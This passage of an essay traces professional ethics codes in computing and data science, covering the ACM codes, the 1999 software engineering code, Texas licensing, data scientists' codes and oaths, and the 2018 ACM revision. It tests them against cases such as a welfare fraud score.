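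The analysis, as Kremer summarises it, starts with imperative 1.7 on privacy, whose guidelines oblige professionals to protect data about individuals from unauthorised access. Two leadership imperatives require managers to assess the needs of everyone a system affects and to verify that it protects personal privacy. The company's officials therefore ought not to accept weak security. Diane should first try to educate them, which the analysis bases on imperative 2.7 on promoting public understanding of computing. If that fails, she has to consider imperative 2.6, on honouring contracts and assigned responsibilities, and may have to choose between her contract and her obligation to protect privacy.

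Diane has already tried to educate the officials when the case begins, so the analysis leaves her original question unanswered. The code identified the duties that conflict but had no provision giving one of them priority, which left her to weigh them herself. In 2016 the ACM's ethics committee proposed adding such a provision. The duties the code assigns to the company's leaders would solve the problem, but only if those leaders belonged to the ACM or cared about its views.

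A second case has a much clearer answer. An employment agency asks for a system that lists white applicants ahead of nonwhite ones, and men ahead of women. The designer should ask why, and should refuse to build the system if the client intends to discriminate. The code's imperative on fairness rules out building it, the duty to respect existing laws also supports refusing, and no serious duty weighs against refusal. The paper accepted that the code does not precisely prescribe what to do in its cases, but pointed out that the code identifies some decisions as unacceptable. By that standard the code has normative content, but it has more where the law already gives an answer than where, as in Diane's case, the law leaves the decision to the professional.

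They also imagined a sequel in which the designer refuses and later discovers that a friend has built the system just as the client wanted. The designer must then decide whether to expose a former client. The code had correctly ruled out building the system that way, but this made no difference to the applicants. Davis's theory of codes as conventions predicts this result when too few practitioners follow the convention.

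### Eighty clauses for software engineers

The most serious attempt at a specific code came from an effort to make software engineering a profession. In 1994 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society formed a joint committee to set standards on which, Gotterbarn and colleagues reported, "industrial decisions, professional certification, and educational curricula can be based". A multinational task force delivered its first draft of a code in December 1996. It published the third draft in both societies' magazines in November 1997, with a ballot for readers. The ACM approved version 5.2 in November 1998, and the Computer Society did so in December.

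The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* has eighty clauses grouped under eight principles, which cover the public, the client and employer, the product, professional judgement, management, the profession, colleagues and the engineer's own learning. Many of the clauses concern ordinary working situations that earlier codes did not address. Engineers must state how uncertain their estimates of cost and schedule are (3.09), treat maintenance as seriously as new development (3.15), and tell the client or employer promptly if they think a project is likely to fail (2.06). Managers must offer due process to anyone charged with violating the code (5.10).

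The final version lists the public first, whereas the third draft had begun with the product. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* (1999), which introduced the code to ACM members, calls the obligation to the public "the final arbiter in all decisions". Several clauses on other subjects repeat this ranking. Engineers must keep an employer's secrets where this is consistent with the public interest and the law (2.05), and may promote an interest adverse to their employer only if a higher ethical concern is at stake (2.09). The preamble also suggests thinking about the public by considering how reasonably well-informed people would view a decision and how it would affect "the least empowered".

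Diane is better off under this code than under the ACM's. Clause 1.03 would forbid her to approve the system unless she had good grounds for believing that it did not diminish privacy, and she believes that it does. She must serve her client only in ways consistent with the public interest, so the contract no longer carries the same weight as privacy if the client's employees count as members of the public. They do under the definition that Luegenbiehl and Davis proposed for the Challenger astronauts, because the employees cannot protect themselves against a weakness nobody has told them about. But the code does not contain that definition, so Diane would have to supply it herself.

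Not every clause is as firm as 1.03. Clause 1.02 tells engineers to "moderate" the interests of employers, clients and users with the public good, which sounds more like balancing than giving the public priority. The ban on prejudice (8.07) comes under a heading that requires engineers only to "continually endeavor" to comply. The drafters left that clause open-ended so that it could cover new social concerns. As a result, the designer working for the employment agency would find a weaker rule against discrimination here than in the ACM's shorter code of 1992.

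### The drafters' quarrel over detail

Donald Gotterbarn, who had also worked on the 1992 code, chaired the task force. *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You* (Gotterbarn, 1999) describes a dispute between two groups of reviewers, in which any wording that satisfied one group was unacceptable to the other. One group believed that professionals of good character need only a push in the right direction, so it wanted an inspiring text with little detail. The other wanted the code to spell out rights and duties precisely, and one reviewer asked for a measurement for every imperative, such as the exact number of tests needed for adequate testing.

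The task force settled the matter by publishing two versions. The short one states the eight principles, and the full one adds the clauses. According to a passage at the head of the short version, the details can become "legalistic and tedious" without the ideals, and the ideals can become "high sounding but empty" without the details. The task force thereby conceded a point to critics of codes, nearly twenty years before Green repeated the charge. The passage also fairly describes how the two parts work together. The principle about the public gives the reason for clause 1.04, on disclosing dangers, and the clause specifies what acting in the public interest involves for an engineer in a particular situation.

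Some reviewers objected to a clause requiring engineers to ensure an appropriate methodology on any project, because only a project manager could do so. Others disliked the duty to follow professional standards, arguing that being first to market justified abandoning them. Most changes, though, made the rules stricter. A draft of clause 6.08 told engineers to take responsibility for correcting "significant" errors. Most reviewers wanted to delete the adjective so that nobody could admit to finding many errors but deny that any was significant. Reviewers also widened the duty to disclose dangers so that it covered "actual or potential" ones. They replaced a requirement to be truthful with one to "avoid deception", which also covers an engineer who says nothing false but leaves out something important.

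The task force refused to include technical standards. One proposal would have required path testing, which exercises the different routes through a program, for all software with a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent routes) above 12. According to Gotterbarn, techniques improve constantly and revising the code takes at least a year, so the code would probably have been obsolete "the moment it was approved". He adds that endorsing some methods and omitting others might have discouraged people from developing better ones. The code therefore tells engineers to ensure "adequate" testing and to choose the most appropriate of the available standards, in the hope that those standards would become clearer with time.

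### Texas offers a licence

Computing societies could do little to an engineer who ignored the code, because software engineers did not have to belong to any organisation. Gotterbarn acknowledged that there were "no realistic sanctions". Penalties would come only if the public and legislators began to treat a breach of the code as negligence or malpractice.

A state licence seemed the obvious way to do that. In June 1998, five months before the ACM approved the code, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a distinct discipline. Speed (1999), in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?*, reports that because no examination existed yet, applicants needed a suitable degree, sixteen years of experience (or twelve with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. The board also started work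 on an examination and asked the two computing societies for help.

The ACM set up a panel to advise on its answer. When the panel asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, they said it was to assure public safety. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, a statement of the ACM Council's position, the panel concluded that no available form of licensing could assure it. An architect can sign off a building because there are agreed ways to judge whether it will stand up, but "we do not have building codes for programs". Another weakness was that the scheme applied to consultants but exempted industry engineers who worked full time on their own employer's products, even those at companies making safety-critical systems. Some Council members suspected that engineering bodies saw software as a new source of fees.

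Some members of the panel disagreed, because they thought that licensing was coming anyway and the ACM should help to do it well, or that starting the process would make the field mature. Amr El-Kadi, who had served on the task force for the code, argued publicly for licensing. But in May 1999 the Council declared that it opposed licensing, which it called premature and an ineffective remedy for unreliable software. The ACM kept working with the Computer Society on a body of knowledge for software engineers for another year. It left their joint committee in June 2000 because the Council believed that licensing had become the committee's main business.

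ACM (2002) later gave two further reasons. First, the only legal way to get a licence was to qualify as a professional engineer, which meant passing examinations in subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Second, the public would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce dependable software, and the state of knowledge did not justify that guarantee.

Both arguments are strong against the licence on offer but weaker against licensing in general, because a licence can also establish that someone has accepted certain duties and will lose the right to practise for ignoring them. A board can enforce such duties without a theory of program structure, for example by disciplining an engineer who knew of a danger and concealed it.

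### What became of the examination

The Texas licence had little effect, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), by two professors who had opposed it. In four years, no student had asked them about the licence, and graduates working at Texas software companies found it "basically invisible". As a precaution, the professors renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

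Their evidence was informal, but the national figures are consistent with it. A group that included the Computer Society and the Texas board developed a software engineering examination, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered in 2013. By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, and NCEES decided to stop offering it after April 2019. The April 2017 examination drew 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

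One obstacle was the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensure committee, said that many competent software engineers had not studied for anything like it, and recommended that those who had take the computer engineering examination. A bigger obstacle was that hardly anyone needed the licence. Tim Miller of NCEES told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an examination if state boards do not regulate the work.

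British experience suggests that a better examination would not have been enough. By 1999, software engineers in the United Kingdom had been able to become chartered for almost a decade without mastering thermodynamics, and they could lose the title for breaking a code of conduct. Trevor Burridge, a consultant whose account appeared alongside Speed's, found that only a small minority applied. Few candidates had chartered status, so employers did not ask for it, and candidates therefore did not seek it.

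The software engineers' code lost less than it might seem. A Texas licence would have brought engineers under the state board's own rules rather than the code's eighty clauses, and most employees would have been exempt. Davis had also found that codes written for licensing boards tend to demand less. Some companies adopted the code voluntarily, among them Siemens's software centre in Bangalore and the Royal Mail in Britain, and some employers wrote it into employment contracts. That gave it some force but left enforcement to the employer, who is least likely to punish an engineer for putting the employer's interests ahead of the public's. Otherwise the code survived mainly as an aid to judgement. Gotterbarn and Miller (2009) used it that way in *The Public Is the Priority* to work through three cases, two of them from the news.

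### The price of being specific

A rule requiring a specific technique, such as path testing, would have become outdated, and reviewers would have argued over the number 12. The drafters instead referred to standards outside the code, which works only if such standards exist. In 1999 the ACM's panel found that standards for the safety of programs mostly did not. The drafters could not have made the word "adequate" in clause 3.10 more precise, because the profession did not yet know how much testing was enough. The ACM thought a licence would be misleading for the same reason.

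Specific duties about conduct were much easier to write and keep current. Reviewers closed loopholes by striking out "significant" or adding "potential", and no later change in computing has made those edits obsolete. The same is true of the 1972 privacy list and the IEEE's old rule on gifts. Societies that dropped this kind of detail in the early 1990s could not plausibly blame the pace of technology. Such rules do reduce support among members, since someone who would happily endorse human well-being may balk at a duty to report a colleague or turn down a gift. A society whose members can leave and still work in the field therefore has good reason to avoid imposing such duties.

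Procedural rules also need somebody to receive complaints. Clauses 6.12 and 6.13 require an engineer who detects a significant violation to raise it with the people involved or, if that is clearly impossible, counter-productive or dangerous, to report it to "appropriate authorities". A civil engineer would know to write to the state licensing board, but a programmer at a software company in 1999 had no obvious authority to contact unless the violation also broke the law.

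## 2013 to 2018: Codes and oaths for data scientists

Data scientists had even less professional structure than software engineers had in 1999. They had no licence, no standard training and no single society, and they disagreed about who counted as a data scientist. Several groups wrote codes for them anyway, hoping to win public trust and to support individuals whose employers asked for bad work.

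### Who counts as a data scientist

A well-known joking tweet describes a data scientist as someone who knows more statistics than any software engineer and more software engineering than any statistician. *Data science's cultural construction* (2024), a sociological study of how the occupation defined itself on Twitter, uses this as a working definition. The tweet places data science between two established occupations but names no qualification or duty. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that this ambiguity helped the occupation gain recognition, although individual data scientists struggled with it at work.

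For the study, the researcher picked 1,025 tweets by hand between March 2017 and March 2020 and compared them with a collection of 752,815. Commercial and technical motives for building the occupation were prominent, but concern with new practical and ethical standards was also a distinct motive. The hand-picked tweets came partly from people the researcher had met at public events in New York, so the study is a better guide to the field's spokespeople than to its ordinary workers. The spokespeople matter most to the history of codes because they wrote them.

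Michael Walker, a partner in a Denver consultancy, founded the Data Science Association in 2013. He complained to InformationWeek, in *Data Scientists Create Code Of Professional Conduct*, that many people "who really weren't data scientists" had taken the title, and that he had seen "data science malpractice" at client companies. In Abbott's terms this is a claim to jurisdiction, and a consultant stands to gain if clients stop hiring unqualified competitors. Walker also had a reason much like the one Davis drew from the Challenger launch, which was that managers ask analysts to find evidence for a policy they have already chosen, and fire the ones who won't. With a code, he argued, "all of us can band together" and refuse. The association had just over 500 members at the time, so an employer could easily hire someone outside it.

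By 2017 data scientists also faced outside pressure. According to *Engaging the ethics of data science in practice*, critics had come to share the view that data scientists use power carelessly because they do not recognise that they have it. That September the financial data company Bloomberg, the data technology company BrightHive and the volunteer collective Data for Democracy announced that they would draft a code together. In Bloomberg's *Data scientists to develop their own version of the 'Hippocratic Oath'* (2017), Natalie Evans Harris of BrightHive compared the code to the Hippocratic Oath and said data scientists would need something similar "as we professionalize as a community".

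Walker wanted to narrow the occupation, but Data for Democracy opened it to almost everyone. It counted students and civic technologists as data scientists and, for the time being, wanted to hear from anyone who interacts with data, including people who only consume it. A code with such a broad scope is easy to sign up to but hard to make specific, because a student with a spreadsheet and the head of a bank's modelling team have few duties in common.

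Older occupations continued to compete for data scientists. In 2025 the United Kingdom's Office for Statistics Regulation (2025) offered them its own *Code of Practice for Statistics* and listed "professional credibility" as the first benefit.

### Three codes side by side

The University of Guelph textbook chapter *Ethics & Do No Harm* reprints the Data Science Association's code. Cheatography's *Community Principles on Ethical Data Practices Cheat Sheet* lists the principles from the Bloomberg project as of November 2018. The Oxford-Munich *Code of Conduct for Professional Data Scientists* is a draft that Peter Grindrod of Oxford and Juan Bernabé Moreno published in March 2018. The Korean data scientist bahnsville translated it in *데이터 과학자를 위한 윤리/행동강령* after finding many calls for such a code but hardly any finished ones.

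| | Data Science Association, 2013 | Bloomberg, BrightHive and Data for Democracy, 2018 | Oxford-Munich draft, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it mainly protects** | The client, who may be an employer | "Data subjects" and affected communities | Employers, colleagues and the people a model judges |
| **A firm prohibition** | Claiming that "weak or uncertain evidence is strong evidence" | Keeping data after the subject's consent "expires" | Making de-identified information "identifiable" again |
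| **What follows a breach** | A finding of "professional misconduct", but no stated penalty | No procedure | A report, "usually" to a line manager |

### The client's data scientist

Much of the Data Science Association's code closely follows the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, and one passage even states that a data scientist "may represent a client". The code requires data scientists to accept the client's decisions about objectives, keep the client's information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and explain their results well enough for the client to make informed decisions. Lawyers can reasonably concentrate on their own clients because the other side in a dispute usually has a lawyer too, but people whom a bank's model scores for credit do not have a data scientist of their own.

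The rules on evidence are based less on lawyers' rules, and they are stricter than anything comparable in the ACM's codes. Data scientists must rate the quality of their data, disclose failed experiments that count against the client's position, and try to replicate their results, and they must not cherry-pick. An analyst whose manager asks for proof that a favoured policy works can cite these rules in refusing. However, the code requires the analyst to disclose the full results only to the client, not to the public.

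The code is less successful at settling who is a data scientist, which was one of Walker's main complaints. Some of its 56 definitions use terms from the writer Nassim Taleb, such as "Extremistan" and "neomania", that never appear in the rules. It defines a data scientist as a professional who uses scientific methods to "liberate and create meaning from raw data". Since the definition requires no qualification, most of the people Walker wanted to exclude could claim to meet it.

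In the earlier example, a bank wants to release an untested lending model on Friday. Rule 8 requires the analyst to use "reasonable diligence" to avoid harm and to tell the bank about any risks. After that, "the client is responsible for making the decision". The analyst must do more only if they reasonably believe the model will cause harm, and that belief is hard to form about a model nobody has tested.

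Suppose the analyst does test the model, finds that it wrongly rejects older applicants, and cannot persuade the bank to stop using it. Rule 8 requires remedial measures, including "if necessary, disclosure to the proper authorities". But rule 5 forbids revealing information about the client without its consent, except to prevent death, serious injury, or a crime or fraud that would cause substantial financial loss. Wrongly refusing someone a loan may be none of these. If so, the analyst's duty to report the bank conflicts with the duty of confidentiality, and the code doesn't rank them. The software engineers' code had dealt with this problem in 1999 by protecting an employer's secrets only where secrecy is consistent with the public interest.

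### Librarians and data scientists

Trepanier, Shiri and Samek, in *Ethics*, compared the association's code clause by clause with the 2012 code of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions. Librarians have "users", to whom they owe equal access to information, while data scientists have "clients", who may treat information as an asset to exploit. The librarians' code mostly lists goals, such as open access and literacy, whereas the data scientists' code mostly lists things to avoid.

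The comparison shows that an information occupation can define itself by service to everyone, but librarians take a risk if they act on that ideal. Their code supports exposing corruption and asserts a right to free speech at work, but the federation neither enforces it nor expects full compliance. Trepanier and colleagues warn that a code "without a defense structure is debilitating", because librarians who rely on it when they speak out may endanger themselves.

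They go too far in claiming that whistleblowing appears only in the librarians' code, since rule 8 of the data scientists' code sometimes requires disclosure to the authorities. Their table includes one of these disclosure provisions but pairs it with a clause on information literacy from the librarians' code. They also take the misconduct rule as a sign that data scientists face real discipline. But data scientists did not need the association's permission to work, so in practice they could ignore its code about as safely as librarians could ignore theirs.

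### The "Constitutional Convention"

The Bloomberg project aimed to influence individual data scientists, who could then "change their institutions, from the bottom up", according to a project description copied in LittleSis' *BrightHive is/was a member of Data For Good Exchange*. Volunteers wrote a first draft and presented it in San Francisco on 6 February 2018. Dozens of people attended in person and hundreds online, as Lisa Green (2018) recalls in *Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing Presented at Bloomberg's Data for Good Exchange*. Green worked for Domino, a data science software company that contributed to four of the draft's seven topics.

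DJ Patil, former chief data scientist in the Obama administration's science office, spoke at the event and called it the field's "Constitutional Convention", according to the political scientist Virginia Eubanks in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*. The comparison was generous because the principles, unlike a constitution, did not establish who would interpret and enforce them.

The ten principles protect people outside the client relationship much better than the 2013 code does. Practitioners should support the right of anyone affected by their work to an explanation and a remedy, and should record where data came from so that later users can judge it. But the wording is often easy to evade. The first principle is to "consider (if not collect) informed and purposeful consent", which a team could satisfy by thinking about consent and deciding not to ask for it. The eighth is to "respect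 relevant tensions of all stakeholders", with no guidance on how to resolve conflicts between their interests. The principles also call for "actively working to identify and disclose" bias, but don't require anyone to do so before release.

The February draft, as Eubanks quotes it, included a promise to remove data about race, gender, disability and religion "where possible" to reduce bias. The November text replaces this clear instruction with a general one that is harder to break. Dropping the original instruction was probably an improvement, because it could have done harm. A model can infer race from a postcode, and a team that has deleted the race column will find it hard to check whether the model does so.

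In August 2018 Data for Democracy also had a shorter pledge, with five commitments: fairness, openness, reliability, trust and social benefit. Under "trust", signatories first promise to "build public confidence in data practitioners", which is the function Greenwood identified in 1957, but they also promise the public a greater say in how practitioners use data. The pledge was open to anyone and invited people to become "a data defender for life".

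### Lumley on the Oxford-Munich draft

The Oxford-Munich draft is far more detailed, covering sampling, missing data, reused models and the difference between correlation and causation. It would also stop the Friday release. Under clause 1c, characteristics such as age should not put anyone at "any disadvantage within models". Another clause makes data scientists responsible for detecting variables that stand in for protected characteristics, so an analyst who has not looked for them has not complied. Read literally, though, clause 1c would also forbid a life insurer from charging older customers more, which the law often allows.

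The statistician Thomas Lumley left the draft out of his data science course and explained why in *Some things I don't like about the Oxford-Munich Code of Conduct*, on Not Stats Chat. He objects, among other things, that the code presents good organisational practice as ethics. Clause 3a requires every data scientist to keep a "lab book" recording all data and analysis, and makes the book the employer's property. Lumley notes that many data scientists are consultants, and that some analyse data only because they want to know the answer. He thinks contracts should settle whether they keep such a record and who owns it.

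Lumley is right about ownership, but record-keeping can have an ethical purpose. A loan applicant wrongly rejected by a model may need a record of how the bank built the model. The draft does not mention this purpose, and it gives the book to the employer, so the bank decides whether the applicant ever sees it.

Lumley also objects to the technical instructions. Clause 4b requires samples to be "as representative as possible", but statisticians have known since Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934 that deliberately sampling some groups more heavily than others can give better estimates. The Framingham study produced useful predictions of heart disease from a sample that was far from representative of the population. Clause 3c requires data scientists to keep the original data unaltered, but sometimes they ought to destroy identifying details once they have linked two sets of records. Nobody could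 fully comply with both this clause and the Bloomberg project's principle of discarding data when consent expires. Gotterbarn's task force had kept techniques out of the software engineers' code because they would go out of date, but some of these instructions were poor advice from the start.

Lumley also objects that the code presents goals as requirements. Clause 4i says that a data scientist "needs to make the right call" between accuracy and explainability. Lumley replies that everyone would like to, but a code of conduct should demand only what people can achieve. He would accept a duty to explain the consequences of mistaking correlation for causation, because one can tell whether somebody has done it. But he would object to a duty to separate the two clearly, because even experts cannot do this in hard cases.

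Finally, he criticises the opening clause, under which data scientists "will always act in accordance with the law". He argues that this usually adds nothing, and that sometimes the law is wrong and professional conduct requires breaking it. The software engineers' code allowed for that possibility, but the Oxford-Munich draft does not.

### Oaths and a checklist

According to Noyes (2019), Patil argued that technology and data science needed a set of principles "akin to the Hippocratic Oath". He expected the harm from data to increase, and mentioned data breaches, accidents with self-driving vehicles and racially biased algorithms. The Conversation's *A Hippocratic oath for data science* reports that the mathematician Hannah Fry made a similar proposal in 2019. Her reason was that mathematicians learn ethics as an afterthought, while medical students meet it on their first day.

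The National Academies' *Data Science for Undergraduates* (2018) proposed an oath adapted from a modern version of the doctors' oath, and described it as "necessary but not sufficient". Those who take it promise to respect the privacy of data subjects, to remember that data "represent real people and situations", and to let compassion, among other virtues, outweigh "the algorithm's precision". A doctor can make an exception for one patient, but it is unclear how a data scientist would do this with a model used to decide thousands of cases, since a change that helps some applicants may hurt others. The oath offers those who keep it the hope of "vitality and virtuosity" but carries no penalty for breaking it.

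Eubanks wrote her alternative in response to the February 2018 draft, which she called "ambitious, if vague". She agreed that working data scientists should lead in writing their own code. But most of the draft came from people in industry and academia, and she thought they could also learn from the targets of the most punitive systems. In interviews for her book *Automating Inequality*, families had told her that such systems worsened bias and violated their rights.

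Some lines of her "Oath of Digital Non-Harm" are as general as those she criticised, such as a promise to create "bridges for human potential, not barriers". Others are much firmer. When informed consent conflicts with convenient design, "informed consent will always prevail", whereas the Bloomberg project's principles left that choice to judgement. Data scientists must not keep data "just because I can" or design a system that "overturns an established legal right of the poor". An engineer could cite this last promise to refuse to build a system that cuts off benefits without the hearing the law requires. It would not help where the poor have no such right, or where the agency hires another contractor.

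Patil himself doubted that oaths were enough. In O'Reilly's *Of oaths and checklists* (2018), he, Hilary Mason and Mike Loukides argued that people take an oath once and forget it, that its principles are too broad to guide work, and that it can give cover to organisations that behave badly. They thought the field already had good standards, and *Doing Good Data Science*, from the same series, praises the ACM's code as "clear, concise, and surprisingly forward-thinking". They argued that data scientists lacked a way to put such principles into practice, and proposed a checklist of thirteen questions, inspired by surgeons' checklists.

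One item on the checklist is whether the team has tested for "disparate error rates among different user groups". The bank's analyst could not honestly tick that box on Friday. But a team that finds a large disparity can tick it and release the model anyway, which is the same gap as in the invented testing clause in the first section. A reminder is enough for surgeons because they already agree that a sponge should not stay in the patient, but data scientists do not agree on how unequal a model's errors may be.

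An oath or a checklist also might not reach the people in charge. Asked in *Is there a data science code of ethics?* about the lessons of trying to set global guidelines for collecting and distributing data, Patil replied that a hospital's administrators may never have taken the doctors' oath and may be willing to sell patients' data. A central objection in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data* is that an oath for data scientists would largely penalise workers and let the companies that profit from the data avoid responsibility. The paper adds that campaigning for an oath might still help to change the industry's culture.

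### Beyond the older computing codes

The data codes deal with harms that can occur even when the software works correctly. Such a program can mislead people if an analyst selects only the favourable results, or expose them if someone combines two anonymous datasets. The ACM had covered the collection, retention and disposal of personal data in 1972, and the software engineers' code called for accurate and lawfully obtained data. Neither dealt with inferred information, but a clause in the Oxford-Munich draft treats whatever an algorithm infers about a person, such as an illness guessed from shopping habits, as if it were personal data that the person had supplied.

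In other ways the newer texts are weaker. None of them clearly puts the public before the employer, as the software engineers' code did in 1999. The Bloomberg project came closest with its promise to "set people before data", but the hard choices are usually between people and a client. All three also contain little about managers. The ACM's 1992 code had a section for leaders, and the software engineers' code forbade managers to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. Under the Oxford-Munich draft, a data scientist who suspects a breach normally reports it to the line manager of the person involved, but that manager may have ordered the work. Walker had wanted a code because employers could fire a data scientist who refused and "get someone else", but his association's code contains no rule against this.

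## 2018: The ACM rewrites its code

While volunteers were drafting codes for data scientists, the ACM was replacing its 1992 code. Its Council adopted the new code on 22 June 2018. This code is the best test of the criticism that computing codes state no obligations to society, because its drafters received a version of that criticism during the consultation and published a response.

### Three public drafts

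Donald Gotterbarn, who had led the work on the software engineers' code, chaired the task force. Its members included Michael Davis, who had defended engineering codes as conventions among practitioners. In the booklet ACM issued with the code, the association's president, Cherri Pancake, calls the code "a contract among ourselves as professionals", nearly the phrase Luegenbiehl and Davis had used about engineers.

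The ACM published a first draft in December 2016 and two more over the next thirteen months. People could comment online or by email, and the task force ran workshops and focus groups at two conferences. The ACM also published an annotated comparison of the second and third drafts. Together with the final text, it shows where the wording became firmer or looser.

| Subject | Wording in a draft | Final wording |
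|---|---|---|
| **Rank of the public good (preamble)** | "a primary consideration" | "the primary consideration" |
| **Duty to the public (preamble)** | Professionals "must always support the public good" | They "should reflect" on their impact, "consistently supporting the public good" |
| **Groups whose interests conflict (1.1)** | Priority for "the least advantaged" | Priority for "those less advantaged" |
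| **Personal data (1.6)** | People can remove it "where appropriate" | People can "delete" it |
| **The public good in a project (3.1)** | "an explicit criterion for quality" | "an explicit consideration" |
| **Missing standards of care (3.7)** | "there may be a duty to develop them" | Professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed" |

The change to principle 3.1 matters more than it seems to, because a team can satisfy a consideration just by thinking about it, whereas a product can fail to meet a criterion.

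Many people who commented on the first draft wanted definitions of "harm" and "public good". The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM that they had refused because social values change, and because principle 2.2 already requires professionals to maintain their skill in ethical reflection, so they should be able to work out what such terms mean. The second reason doesn't address cases where two skilled professionals reflect and still disagree about the meaning.

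Some respondents then complained that "the public good" was so vague as to be meaningless. The drafters replied in *ACM Code of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a code for a global audience could use a general term, pick particular societies, try to list all the relevant ones, or drop the word "society". They chose the general term and said it covered everyone affected. They conceded that people may differ about what is good in a particular situation, but said that a broad sense of good still "resonates with people". That is probably true, but people usually consult a code about a particular situation. The drafters also left out a more useful option, which is to keep the general term and say whose interests come first, as Principle 1.1 partly does.

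Other readers thought the draft demanded too much. *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*, a letter in Communications of the ACM, urged members to reject the changes, arguing in part that they would create "real obligations" to enforce hiring quotas or priorities. The third draft had told professionals to strive to build diverse teams. The final text tells them to "foster fair participation of all people", which is harder to object to or to break. The letter may not have caused this change, but it illustrates the trouble Gotterbarn's earlier task force had with specific clauses.

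### Where the content is

The code kept the 1992 arrangement of short principles with guidance under each, and most of its normative content is in the guidance. The heading of principle 1.1 is an instruction to contribute to society and to human well-being. This advice, which Green quoted in its 1992 wording, does not rule out anything a professional is likely to propose. The 2018 guidance adds that when the interests of several groups conflict, the less advantaged should get "increased attention and priority". The drafters based this on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the people who are worst off.

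This sentence ranks one part of the public above another. The software engineers' code had only suggested considering how a decision would affect "the least empowered". But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and a software team has to decide who counts as less advantaged and how much priority they should get. The rest of the guidance on 1.1 is weaker, mostly a request that professionals "consider" whether their work will meet social needs and be widely accessible.

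The preamble and principle 3.1 put the public good first. An employee whose manager wants to hide a dangerous flaw can cite either, because neither makes an exception for profit. They help less when a decision benefits some people and hurts others, because both groups are part of the public. Principle 3.1 also requires a team to consider the public good explicitly at every stage of a project, from research to disposal, but the team can do so and still carry on as planned.

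Principle 1.6, on privacy, has the most content of the six passages. Professionals should collect only the minimum personal information necessary, set and enforce limits on how long it is kept, and tell the people concerned what those limits are. They should not use the information for a new purpose without consent. These rules prohibit things companies often want to do. The principle also makes clear whom the duty protects and why, since technology can collect information about people quickly and cheaply without their knowledge. The drafters brought the clause into line with the European Union's data protection regulation, which they endorsed. However, the clause gives no guidance on what to do when privacy conflicts with another serious interest, such as catching criminals.

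Principle 2.5 requires thorough evaluations of systems and their risks. When commenters asked for guidance on artificial intelligence, the drafters first replied that such duties followed from the general principles, but the final text mentions machine learning and calls for "extraordinary care" with it. That phrase is vague, but the guidance adds that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the team must either reassess them frequently as people use the system or not deploy it. A company that released such a system and then moved its staff to the next project would therefore break the code. Professionals must also report any issue that might result in major risk, although the guidance doesn't specify who the "appropriate parties" to receive the report are.

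Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure, such as those used in health care or government. The leaders responsible for these systems should establish policies for fair access and keep monitoring how society uses them. If no suitable standard of care exists, professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops one. This sensibly addresses a problem with the software engineers' code of 1999, which referred to outside standards that mostly did not exist. But because the duty falls on computing professionals in general, any one of them can easily leave it to the others.

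The one firm duty in Principle 1.2, on harm, is to report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders then do nothing, blowing the whistle "may be necessary". Most of the remaining guidance depends on what counts as justified.

### A fraud score for welfare claimants

Suppose a city pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom about 1,000 are committing fraud. It asks a contractor's team to build a score that flags claimants for fraud checks. The city will investigate the 5,000 people with the highest scores and stop their payments while it does so. It offers the team its own benefit records and records from schools and clinics. It doesn't want claimants to know about the score, in case the dishonest ones learn how to avoid it.

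In a trial, the score flags 5,000 people, 600 of whom are committing fraud. Checking 5,000 people at random would have found about 50, so the score is twelve times as effective. But the other 4,400 are honest and would lose their income for weeks. Honest claimants born abroad are three times as likely to be flagged as other honest claimants.

The code rules out much of this plan. Families gave their information to schools and clinics for other purposes, so principle 1.6 forbids using it without their consent. The same principle calls for policies that let people understand what data an organisation collects and how it uses that data, so the city could keep the exact formula secret but not the existence of the score. Stopping payments is also hard to defend. Principle 1.2 requires professionals to minimise all harm, and stopping payments does avoidable harm if investigators can do their work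 while the city continues to pay.

The code also requires steps that the city hasn't planned. Under principle 1.4, on fairness, even careful decision processes should offer some way to redress grievances, so claimants need to be able to challenge a flag. Principle 2.5 requires the team to evaluate the score's risks and reassess them after launch. One risk is that a model trained on past investigations may learn where investigators used to look rather than where fraud occurs. Since a city's benefit system is part of its infrastructure, principle 3.7 requires continual monitoring.

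After these changes, the code permits the score. It contains no objection to predicting fraud or to investigating people because a model has flagged them.

The code leaves some of the hardest questions open. The city would investigate about seven honest people for every fraudster it caught, and nothing in the code indicates whether that is too many. The code also doesn't specify how unequal the errors may be. Discrimination on the basis of nationality violates principle 1.4, so the model can't use nationality as an input. But it might rely on addresses and gaps in employment, which are associated with being born abroad. One engineer could argue that this is not discrimination "on the basis of" nationality, and a colleague could answer that, under the same principle, professionals should avoid systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people".

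The priority for less advantaged groups seems to favour claimants over taxpayers. But the city can reply that it will spend the recovered money on honest claimants, who are just as poor as the people it wrongly investigates, so both sides would be speaking for the less advantaged. The earlier wording, "the least advantaged", might have helped a little more, because it would have directed the team to whichever claimants were worst off.

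The code also doesn't cover whether the city should be looking for fraud among claimants at all, rather than among contractors who overcharge it. Principle 2.6 makes a professional's ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. A member of the team may therefore refuse the job, but the code gives no guidance on whether they should.

If the city insists on using the clinic records, the ACM code is more helpful than the Data Science Association's, which left the duties of confidentiality and disclosure in conflict. Principle 1.7 lets professionals reveal confidential information to "appropriate authorities" when it is evidence of a breach of the law or of the code itself. An engineer could therefore report the misuse of the records even if the misuse was legal, provided an authority was willing to listen.

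### Who decides that a harm is justified

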